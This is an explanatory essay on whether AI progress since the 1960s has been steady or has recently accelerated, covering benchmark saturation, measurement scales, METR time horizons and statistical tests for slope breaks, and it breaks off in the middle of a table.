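# Has AI progress been steady since the 1960s, or has it recently accelerated? The evidence and how to read it

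## What steady progress and acceleration mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that do things people associate with intelligence, such as playing chess, translating text or writing software. The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and by the 1960s early programs could prove theorems and play board games. Researchers disagree about whether progress since then has been fairly steady or has sped up at one or more dates. The disagreement matters because forecasters extend past trends, and a steady trend and an accelerating one soon produce very different forecasts.

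### The periods of AI research

Most AI programs of the 1960s were symbolic. Programmers wrote facts and rules as explicit symbols, and the computer searched through combinations of them for a proof, a plan or a move. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) held typed conversations by matching patterns in the user's sentences. Most of these programs worked only on small problems, because the number of combinations rises steeply as a problem grows. Funders lost patience, and after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government cut most of its support. The American defence research agency DARPA also made cuts at about the same time. Researchers later called such a collapse of money and interest an "AI winter".

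Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as large sets of if-then rules. XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for Digital Equipment Corporation, checked and completed customers' computer orders. The rules were expensive to maintain and failed on unforeseen cases, and a second AI winter began at the end of the decade. Developers tested each expert system against specialists in its own field, so few scores from the period allow comparisons between systems.

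In the 1990s the field turned towards statistical learning. Researchers fitted models to examples, such as recordings with transcripts or sentences with translations, instead of writing rules by hand. A fitted model must be tested on examples that weren't used to fit it, and shared test sets with published scores became routine.

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers of simple computing units, joined by adjustable connections. Its breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered such a network in the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs and won by a wide margin. The basic ideas were decades old, but large datasets and cheap parallel hardware were newer.

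Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text from very large collections of writing. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind them, in 2017. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. One model could now answer exam questions, translate and write programs, so researchers could give it dozens of unrelated tests.

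In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, meaning a language model that learns to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, reports that within the same few months developers spent more computation on running models, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and had models write out their reasoning. They also built agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

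### Five shapes of a record

A record of progress plots some measure against time. The points usually mark the frontier, the best result any system had achieved by each date. The slope is how much the measure rises per year. If the record is a straight line, y = a + bt, the slope b is constant, and progress is steady on the scale of that axis.

A line with a break changes slope at some date and keeps the new slope. A jump is a one-off rise in level, after which the old slope can resume. The two are easy to confuse at first. If an index that gains 10 points a year jumps by 15 points and then goes on gaining 10 a year, it stays 15 points above its old path. If its slope instead rises to 15 points a year, it is also 15 points above the old path after three years, but 50 points above it after ten.

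The newest data leave room to confuse a single jump with a faster pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that Anthropic's publicly available models can be read as showing a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But he argues that when the company's unreleased models are included, a single jump no longer explains the data, and the pace itself appears to have increased.

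The remaining two shapes are defined using exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is therefore constant. In the invented numbers below, quantity A doubles every year. Quantity B multiplies by 2 in the first year, by 3 in the second, by 4 in the third, and so on.

| Year | A | Gain in A over the year | Logarithm of A (base 2) | B | Logarithm of B (base 2) |
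|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 720 | 9.5 |

A curves upward on an ordinary axis because each year's gain is twice the last. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiplications, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 16 to 32. On this axis, A rises by the same distance each year, so it forms a straight line. In symbols, if A = A₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, then log₂ A = log₂ A₀ + t/T, which is a line with slope 1/T.

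So "exponential" and "accelerating" are different claims. A is exponential because its doubling time is constant. It would have accelerated on a logarithmic scale only if its doubling time had become shorter. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) makes this point about a well-known chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The chart plots, on a logarithmic scale, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, so a straight line already means exponential progress. A new model above the line gave the impression of something faster.

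Quantity B grows superexponentially. Its doubling time shrinks from twelve months in the first year to under five in the fifth, so its path curves upward even on the logarithmic axis. Some superexponential curves are more extreme. One of the eight curves that Epoch AI fitted to recent data was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the finite date t₀. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributes to many observers an argument for expecting superexponential growth in METR's measure. A system that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should also be able to manage tasks of several months, so each further doubling should come more easily. This argument is a reason to look for superexponential growth, but data are needed to show whether it is happening.

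An S-curve looks exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling. The usual form is the logistic curve, y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t₀ is the midpoint. With a ceiling of 100, a starting value of 1 and an initial pace of about one doubling a year, the curve reaches 7.5 after three years. Pure exponential growth would have reached 8, and with noisy measurements nobody could tell the two apart. After seven years the S-curve is at 56 and the exponential is at 128. It is therefore very hard to tell from early data where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

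Real records seldom fit the definitions neatly. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) used results from Papers With Code, then the largest central collection of AI test scores, and found several patterns among individual tests. Scores on ImageNet grew continuously, scores on the video test UCF101 levelled off, and scores on a test called PROTEINS stayed flat for a time and then rose suddenly. Someone who followed only PROTEINS would have seen stagnation and then a dramatic acceleration, while ImageNet showed neither.

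### The rival answers

Five accounts of the sixty years are in circulation.

- Progress has followed one long trend, and the apparent breaks come from noise or from changes in what people measure.
- The pace rose around 2010 to 2012, when deep learning took hold and developers began to increase the computation they spent on training much faster than before.
- The pace rose in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, as Epoch AI concluded from three of the four measures it examined; a single straight line fitted the fourth best.
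- A further speed-up began in late 2025, as AI systems took on more of the work of AI research: The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores of Anthropic's models have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before.
- The recent pace is a temporary surge, and *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

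Several of these can be true together. A break in 2012 does not rule out another in 2024, and the LessWrong post accepts the faster pace after 2024 and disputes only how long it will last. The slowdown it describes is a forecast, which is weaker support than a measured decline. The case for a speed-up since late 2025 has a different weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

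In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares test-based projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that the tasks AI can handle in real work are far shorter, and have lengthened far more slowly, than the charts imply. If he is right, progress could be accelerating on the tests but much less so in the work they are meant to represent.

### Why no measure runs from the 1960s to today

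We can't settle the question by plotting every system's score on the same test, because no test works for all the systems built since the 1960s. The history of one popular test shows why such a test doesn't exist.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. MMLU, published in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics, and random guessing scores 25%. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, a gain of 42.5 points in about three years. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, a gain of less than 4 points in two years. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical maximum near 93%, and companies have since stopped reporting the score.

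AI kept improving after 2023, even though MMLU scores almost stopped rising. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test released in early 2025, rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% by April 2026. MMLU scores levelled off because the test had no questions left that the best models could still learn to answer. Researchers call this saturation, when the best scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes the top systems.

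*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index for benchmarks. It divides the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ by the gap's expected statistical error, √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]. Here m is an effective number of questions, set to the square root of the true number so that very large tests do not dominate. If R is the result, the saturation index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading models' scores become indistinguishable.

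Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, so m is 100. With leading scores of 92% and 90%, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which is classed as high saturation. With scores of 92% and 80%, R is about 2.5 and the index is close to zero.

Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined were saturated, and older ones more often than newer ones. The exact share is less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks, because it depends heavily on the square root in the formula. With the full 10,000 questions in the formula instead, the gap between 92% and 90% would count as clearly real, and the index would fall to almost zero. When they tried this substitution on their own data, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.

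Their definition also separates saturation from stagnation, in which the leading systems' scores are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling. Scores on a stagnant benchmark can start rising again when a new kind of model arrives, as in the PROTEINS record, where a flat stretch is followed by a burst of progress.

When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores start low again. The replacements also test different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes MMLU-Pro as a harder version of MMLU, LiveBench as a test built from recent questions so that models are less likely to have seen them, and Humanity's Last Exam as a set of deliberately difficult questions from experts. It concludes that these benchmarks share no single scale of difficulty. A score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam therefore cannot be plotted on the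 same axis as 45% on MMLU.

Shorter useful lives for benchmarks would not by themselves show that AI progress is faster, because a benchmark also stops being useful quickly when its designers make it only slightly too hard for the best current models. *EvalSafetyGap* treats it as an open question whether useful lives are getting shorter at all, since nobody has yet established this with dated scores and error estimates.

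METR tried to escape the cycle by grading tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. That scale also runs out of hard tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Early AI systems are the hardest to place on a common scale with later ones. A 1960s theorem-proving program could not read an MMLU question, so it has no MMLU score, and a current model would get full marks on many of the exercises that were hard for early programs. To join two tests into one scale, researchers need systems that score between the minimum and maximum on both, and no series of such systems connects the symbolic programs to the language models. The long records either follow a single task,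 such as chess, or measure inputs, such as computation. Records of general ability cover only the last few years, and researchers disagree about how much ability one unit on those scales represents.

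## Theory: how the choice of scale can create or hide an acceleration

Whether progress appears to accelerate depends partly on how we convert performance into numbers. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurement scales by how much their numbers mean. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies his types to AI and distinguishes them by how the numbers can be changed without losing their meaning.

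- An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race. Any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original.
- An interval scale also fixes the relative sizes of gaps, as Celsius does for temperature. The permitted changes have the form ax + b, with a above zero, like the conversion to Fahrenheit.
- A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so "twice as much" has a meaning. Length and duration are examples, and the only permitted change is a change of unit.

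If the best systems of three successive years have values y₁, y₂ and y₃, progress sped up when y₃ − y₂ is larger than y₂ − y₁. Replacing each value x with ax + b, where a > 0, multiplies both gaps by a, so the larger gap stays larger. But a transformation that preserves only the order of the values can change which gap is larger. For example, the values 1, 5 and 8 show a slowdown, with gaps of 4 and 3. Their squares, 1, 25 and 64, are in the same order but show a speed-up, with gaps of 24 and 39.

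If each new best in a series beats the last, relabelling every value with its date turns the series into a straight line. So a claim that progress has become faster needs at least an interval scale, and a claim about doubling needs a ratio scale.

### Scores and error rates

A benchmark score is a ratio scale of correct answers, since 20% is twice as many as 10%, but it isn't necessarily a ratio scale, or even an interval scale, of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first points out that a model that scores zero may still be able to do something easier, and that a saturated test such as MMLU hides further gains.

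The table below shows an invented series of models on one benchmark. Each year the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) grow by the same factor, about 2.7. The fourth column shows how many times the error rate has halved from 100%, which is equivalent to plotting the error rate on a logarithmic axis.

| Year | Score | Gain in score (points) | Halvings of the error rate | Gain in halvings | Natural logarithm of the odds |
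|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | – | 0.07 | – | −3 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | −2 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 0.45 | 0.27 | −1 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.89 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 5 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 3.07 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 6 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 4.40 | 1.33 | 3 |

All three columns describe the same answers to the same questions. Progress in the raw score speeds up until the middle of the period and then slows down. Progress in the logarithm of the error rate speeds up every year, and progress in the logarithm of the odds is exactly steady.

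The appropriate column depends on what the system is for. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where almost all the value may lie in removing the last fraction of a per cent of errors, with a system that searches for scientific breakthroughs, where any success may be transformative. The logarithm of the error rate suits the autopilot better, and the raw success rate suits the search for breakthroughs.

The choice of questions also stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post on the same forum, uses the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark that then had 300 difficult mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The score rises by the same amount whether new training made the model much better at mathematics or gave it one missing skill that 60 similar problems all required.

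Even the ranking of two models in mathematics can depend on how much weight the hardest problems get. The post describes two Gemini 3 models. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60% and 5%.

### Elo ratings and winning odds

Games offer a better-behaved scale. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the gap between two players' ratings, S, into a chance of winning:

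P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. These figures hold at every level of play, so a 100-point gap has the same meaning between beginners as between grandmasters. (If the game allows draws, P is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing.)

Elo ratings are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength s and sets the odds that A beats B at s_A/s_B. Doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against any opponent, and a player with strength zero always loses, so strength is a ratio scale. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant, and is an interval scale. If a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year, its progress is steady in Elo and exponential in strength, which multiplies by 1.78 a year.

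This works because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at chess. But Lewis points out that even here the match is imperfect. The best chess programs now never lose to a human, so measured by wins their strength relative to people would be unlimited, but few would call them infinitely better at chess.

On a test, the odds of winning measure ability even less well. If we treat each question as an opponent, a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 has odds of 3:2, and a pupil who gets 4 out of 10 has odds of 2:3. The ratio of these odds is 9:4, but we wouldn't conclude that the first pupil is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

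### Item response theory

Item response theory is the branch of educational testing that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used an equation of this kind to place AI models and whole benchmarks on one scale. It is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model:

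score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here m is a model and b is a benchmark. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same units. The slope α sets how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability, and is low when the benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty. The link function σ converts the result into a score between 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues use the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

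On a benchmark with α = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has C − D = 0 and scores 50%. A model one unit below the difficulty scores σ(−1), or 27%, and a model two units above it scores σ(2), or 88%. In the other direction, a computer starts from a large collection of scores and finds the values of C, D and α that fit them best. On this benchmark, a model that scores 88% is therefore three units above one that scores 27%, and the step from 50% to 88% counts as twice the step from 27% to 50%.

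The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5's capability is 2.65 on that scale and 150 on the published index, but the two scales differ only in their zero and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

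The intervals matter more, because they depend on the link function. The step from 50% to 88% is twice the step from 27% to 50% on a logistic curve, but only 1.65 times on a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two differ far more near the ends. Going from 88% to 95% is one unit on the logistic curve, the same as going from 27% to 50%, but less than a third as much on the straight line. It is hard to tell from AI scores which fits better, since the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%. Chess had enough games to decide a similar question, and its ratings moved from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted.

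Changing the curve for all benchmarks at once probably wouldn't alter the broad picture much. But the equation also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks all relate to general capability in this way. Without this assumption, the method becomes Mokken scaling, which gives only a ranking. The Rasch model is stricter and allows only questions with equal slopes. Each unit then has an exact meaning, because it multiplies the odds of success on every question by the same factor. But it still measures only success on those questions, and its relation to usefulness in real work remains unknown.

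### One picture on two scales

The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, though more steeply since 2024. METR's time horizon measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It curves sharply upwards when plotted on a linear axis. Progress looks steady on the ECI chart and explosive on METR's, but Lewis argues that both show essentially the same trend on different vertical scales.

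The equations bear him out. METR fits the chance of success as

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. This is the item response formula again, with log h as capability and log t as difficulty. When capability goes up by equal steps, the horizon multiplies by equal factors. METR didn't simply decree this relation, because models' success could have turned out to have little to do with the logarithm of human time. Ho and colleagues found the same link from the other direction. Their capability score predicted the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85), with h = exp(3.69C − 4.58). On that formula the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, and their straight-line trend of 0.55 units a year becomes a doubling time of about four months.

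In an online discussion of METR's chart, a commenter showed how different a single year of progress can look on the two axes. OpenAI's o3 completed about 66% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. When these results are converted to time horizons, Opus 4.5's is roughly double GPT-5's and triple o3's. A sceptic could plot the raw scores and say that a year of enormous investment had raised the score by nine points. The figures agree with Lewis's estimate that the horizon doubles with about every six points of score, so a nine-point gain multiplies it by 2.8.

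Lewis prefers to measure capability as log h rather than h, because if capability were proportional to h, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. He admits the example is a little unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above trend and its horizon was very uncertain, but in any exponential trend the latest doubling adds as much as all the progress before it.

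This argument appeals to intuition, and one of the people who built METR's test suite gave the commenter a reasonable reply. A complex task usually consists of several simpler ones, they said, so each step up in complexity multiplies the time a person needs. A doubled horizon also shouldn't feel like a doubled benefit, because the user steps in half as often but has more code to understand each time. The overall speed-up may be only about 1.2 times. On this view, the exponential growth is real, but users feel less of it.

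The choice between h and log h determines whether progress looks straight or curved, but it can't remove a sharp break. Suppose a measure's slope doubles at some date. If the axis is stretched smoothly, the slopes just before and just after that date are multiplied by the same number, so the later one is still twice the earlier. Consistent with this, METR's data show a steeper stretch since 2024 on both the logarithm of the horizon and the raw score. To remove such a break, the stretching of the scale would have to change abruptly at exactly the level that models had reached at the time. Lewis thinks both scales may have such a change.

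### Benchmarks shaped by the models they test

Designers want benchmarks that separate current and near-future models, so the tests change as the models do. Around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, many new benchmarks appeared in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. An index that relies increasingly on such tests will give higher scores to the models that are best at them. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes (α) about 1.5 times those of earlier ones. The equation is supposed to correct for differences in slope, but the correction depends on all benchmarks sharing one curve.

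About the easiest quarter of METR's task suite consists of single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer projects. The frontier began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the single actions to the projects. A long project resembles a chain of single actions that must all succeed. If a model's reliability on each action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of 20 rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement in single actions would therefore produce faster gains once models reached the projects. If so, the ECI and the time horizon began rising faster at the same time because both started using reasoning tests to measure reasoning models, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

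Lewis says the evidence for this is far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if AI had really sped up and the equation had handled the new benchmarks correctly. The older benchmarks may also have low slopes only because recent models all score close to the maximum on them. A commenter proposed two tests: refit the index with other link functions, and score each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis guessed that the speed-up would survive the first test and shrink only mildly in the second. He wouldn't count that as proof of a real acceleration, but if the speed-up didn't survive, he would count that as strong evidence against one. Since he expects it to mostly survive, his argument is better as a reason for wider error bars than as an explanation of the apparent speed-up in 2024.

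A related problem affects any scale that estimates a question's difficulty from how well models do on it. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of progress in AI agents, calls it circular to use such a scale to learn how capability relates to difficulty. It adds that on agent benchmarks, newer models usually come with newer scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools, so a gain on hard tasks may come from either the model or the scaffold.

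In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to avoid this circularity by calculating difficulty before anyone attempts the question. In his test, a model has to continue a sequence, such as a list of countries in some hidden order. The difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest description that a reference language model can turn into the right continuation, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it needs. In practice, he can find a short description but can't prove that it is the shortest. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work of a blind search for the answer. In a trial with twelve models, scores fell as calculated difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79), and the resulting ability estimates correlated with the ECI at 0.76.

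The result is a ratio scale, but it measures only skill at finding patterns in sequences. The question about h and log h also applies here, because steady progress in bits is exponential progress in search effort. One round of testing gives no rate of change, so we cannot yet use the method to determine whether AI has accelerated.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The arithmetic of chains was already central to a dispute in 2022 and 2023. Wei and colleagues (2022) used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose abruptly, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted the rise.

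Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the sharp rises came mostly from how researchers had scored the answers. If a task's answer has ten symbols and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each symbol right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per symbol it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 95% it scores 60%. As accuracy per symbol rises gradually, the all-or-nothing score stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply.

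*CurveShift* accepts this conclusion and describes the jumps as largely artefacts of nonlinear or discontinuous metrics. But Du and colleagues (2024) found what seem to be exceptions, tasks on which models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. A steep curve can also be accurate for some users. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number can't use one with only eight correct digits, so for them the ability does arrive late and quickly. The dispute was about how abilities change as models get larger, but the same illusion can appear in a record over time if developers keep making models larger.

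### What survives on ordinal data

In the comments on the post's LessWrong copy, *General capability*, one reader suggested solving the problem by taking the logarithm of the time horizon, which produces straight lines. Lewis replied that a logarithmic axis is convenient for plotting the data but doesn't show whether the thing people care about grows with the horizon or with its logarithm. Another reader took the correlation between the ECI and time horizons as partial validation, because different tests gave similar results. Lewis agreed that it supports a general sense of "more capable". But the correlation is weak evidence about intervals, since the ECI also has a correlation of about 0.97 with its own ranking, which contains no information about the size of gaps.

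On the original forum, a commenter objected that temperature had the same problem. Thermometers that rely on different physical properties agree at the two points used to calibrate them but can differ in between. Scientists dealt with this by choosing measures that predicted the outcomes they needed. That works well for a definite outcome, such as the cost of a finished piece of software, but not for "AI capability" in general, which doesn't specify an outcome. Another commenter liked company revenue as a measure. Revenue is on a ratio scale, but extending its trend can still give absurd results. The commenter noted that the trend would make Anthropic as large as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

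Several useful claims don't require an interval scale, including the basic claim that one model is better than another. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test results, ranked 74 models using its own mix of benchmarks and a Rasch model, and its ranking correlated at 0.84 with the ECI's. So the order is fairly robust to the choice of tests. Ordinal data also show whether the frontier is still advancing and when a system first passed a given milestone.

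Lags can also be compared whatever units we use for capability, because they are measured in months, which form a ratio scale. If open models reach the level of the best closed model after 12 months in one year and after 6 months in a later year, the lag has halved. The same reasoning applies when two developers go from the level of one named model to that of another and one takes half as long.

A field's frontier, however, passes through each level only once. To say that it has sped up, we have to compare different stretches of the scale, which we can't do from order alone. Plotting ranks doesn't solve this. In Lewis's example, a company raises the top rank by one if it holds back a powerful model and then releases it, but by a hundred if it releases the same improvement in a hundred small steps.

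People can still judge some gaps without a formal scale. Lewis compares this with democracy, where most people would agree that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland, though no instrument measures the distances. A large enough acceleration in AI might also be obvious. Most of the speed-ups now in dispute are around a factor of two, and whether a change of that size shows up as an acceleration depends on how the scale's intervals are set.

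## Statistics: testing for a change of slope and dating it

Even on a scale that everyone accepts, noisy scores can appear to change slope when the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed. Statisticians and economists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with economic data. Their methods also work for AI, but most of the difficulty comes from how short AI records are.

### Fitting a line with a bend

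The simplest model of a lasting change of pace is a line with one bend:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here τ (tau) is the date of the break. Before τ the last term is zero, so the slope is b. After τ the last term grows by c every year, so the slope is b + c. The two lines meet at τ, so the model cannot represent a jump. If a record jumps and then returns to its old slope, fitting this model may produce a change of slope that never happened.

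For a known τ, ordinary least squares finds the a, b and c that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared gaps between the scores and the line. To find τ, a computer tries many dates, fits the line for each one and keeps the date with the smallest RSS. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes such a search over 5,000 candidate dates. The search skipped the first and last tenths of the period, because a bend near the edge would depend on very few scores.

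This example uses eight invented yearly scores, for years 0 to 7: 23, 24, 31, 31, 39, 45, 49 and 58. The best-fitting straight line is y = 20 + 5t. The scores differ from it by 3, −1, 1, −4, −1, 0, −1 and 3, and the squares of these differences add up to 38. The next table shows what happens when we add a bend, searching from year 2 to year 5 so that each stretch covers at least three scores.

| Break date τ | RSS | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio of slopes |
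|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 19.3 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 23.5 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 1.7 |

Year 3 is the best date, and no date between whole years beats it. On this fit, progress roughly doubled in pace.

### Paying for extra parameters

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since it becomes straight when c is zero. So a smaller RSS proves nothing by itself. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a charge for each parameter. For errors that follow a normal curve, and leaving out constants that are the same for every model,

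BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of scores and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lowest BIC wins. A related criterion, AIC, charges 2 per parameter instead of ln n. With eight scores, ln n is 2.08. The table adds a parabola, y = a + bt + ct², whose slope rises gradually with no break at all.

| Model | k | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 38.0 | 16.6 |
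| Bent line, τ = 3 | 4 | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| Parabola | 3 | 15.1 | 11.3 |

The bent line scores 4.1 better than the straight line. A difference of D corresponds roughly to an evidence ratio of e^(D/2), so these scores favour the bend by nearly 8 to 1. For comparison, Epoch AI used 17 record-setting models and reported a ratio of 5.7 for a bend in its capability index.

But the parabola does slightly better than either. The eight scores are some evidence that the pace rose, but not that it rose at a particular date. Comparing only a straight line and a bent one can hide this. Epoch AI compared just those two in its first analysis and left smooth exponential growth for later.

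BIC may also penalize the bend too little. I counted τ as one parameter, as is usual, but a free choice of date gives the model more flexibility than an ordinary coefficient does. If τ counted as three parameters, the bent line's BIC would be 16.7, no lower than the straight line's.

The date is uncertain too. A common rule is to keep every τ for which n ln(RSS) is within 3.84 of its minimum. In the example, this range runs from about year 2.1 to year 4.8, more than a third of the record, and it is only approximate because there are so few scores. Another method is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and runs the whole search again on each. Epoch AI's 90% range for the break date in its index spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024.

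### Why the ordinary test is too lenient

The ordinary way to test a bend is to ask how often noise alone would produce a value of c this far from zero. For one date fixed in advance, we compare the drop in RSS with the noise that remains:

F = (RSS of the straight line − RSS of the bent line) / (RSS of the bent line / (n − 3))

In the example, F is 24.4 / (13.6/5), or 9.0. The usual 5% threshold is 6.6, and the probability of getting 9.0 or higher by chance is 0.03, so a researcher who stopped here would call the bend significant.

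That probability would be correct if someone had named year 3 before seeing the scores, but we chose that year because it gave the largest drop in RSS. Noise makes some date look like a break in almost every record, and a search finds that date. The standard theory doesn't cover this case, because if c is zero, every value of τ describes the same straight line.

Robert Davies worked out how to correct for the search. For each candidate date, compute the t-value of c (its estimate divided by its standard error). Let M be the largest absolute t-value and V the total of its ups and downs as τ moves across the candidate dates. For a large sample and a test in both directions,

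p ≤ 2Φ(−M) + 2V·e^(−M²/2)/√(8π)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The first term is the ordinary probability, and the second is the price of the search. If the t-value hardly changes with τ, the candidate dates are almost the same test and the price is low. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) applied the Davies test to pulsating stars, where astronomers want to know whether the line relating period to brightness changes slope.

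In the example M is 3.0 and V is 2.5, so the formula raises the probability from 0.003 to 0.014. Both figures are too low because the normal curve applies only when the size of the noise is known, and here we have to estimate it from eight scores. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended his results to linear models with unknown noise. A bound of that type gives about 0.085 for the example, compared with 0.03 before correction. The threshold for F rises from 6.6 to about 12.8, and the bend is no longer significant at 5%. The same bound implies that BIC could select the bent line in up to 28% of eight-score records whose true trend is straight.

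Andrews's supremum test takes the largest test statistic over all the candidate dates and compares it with a threshold made for that maximum. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, recalculated the thresholds with 100,000 simulations. These are the values for a change in one parameter:

| Dates searched | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
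|---|---|---|---|
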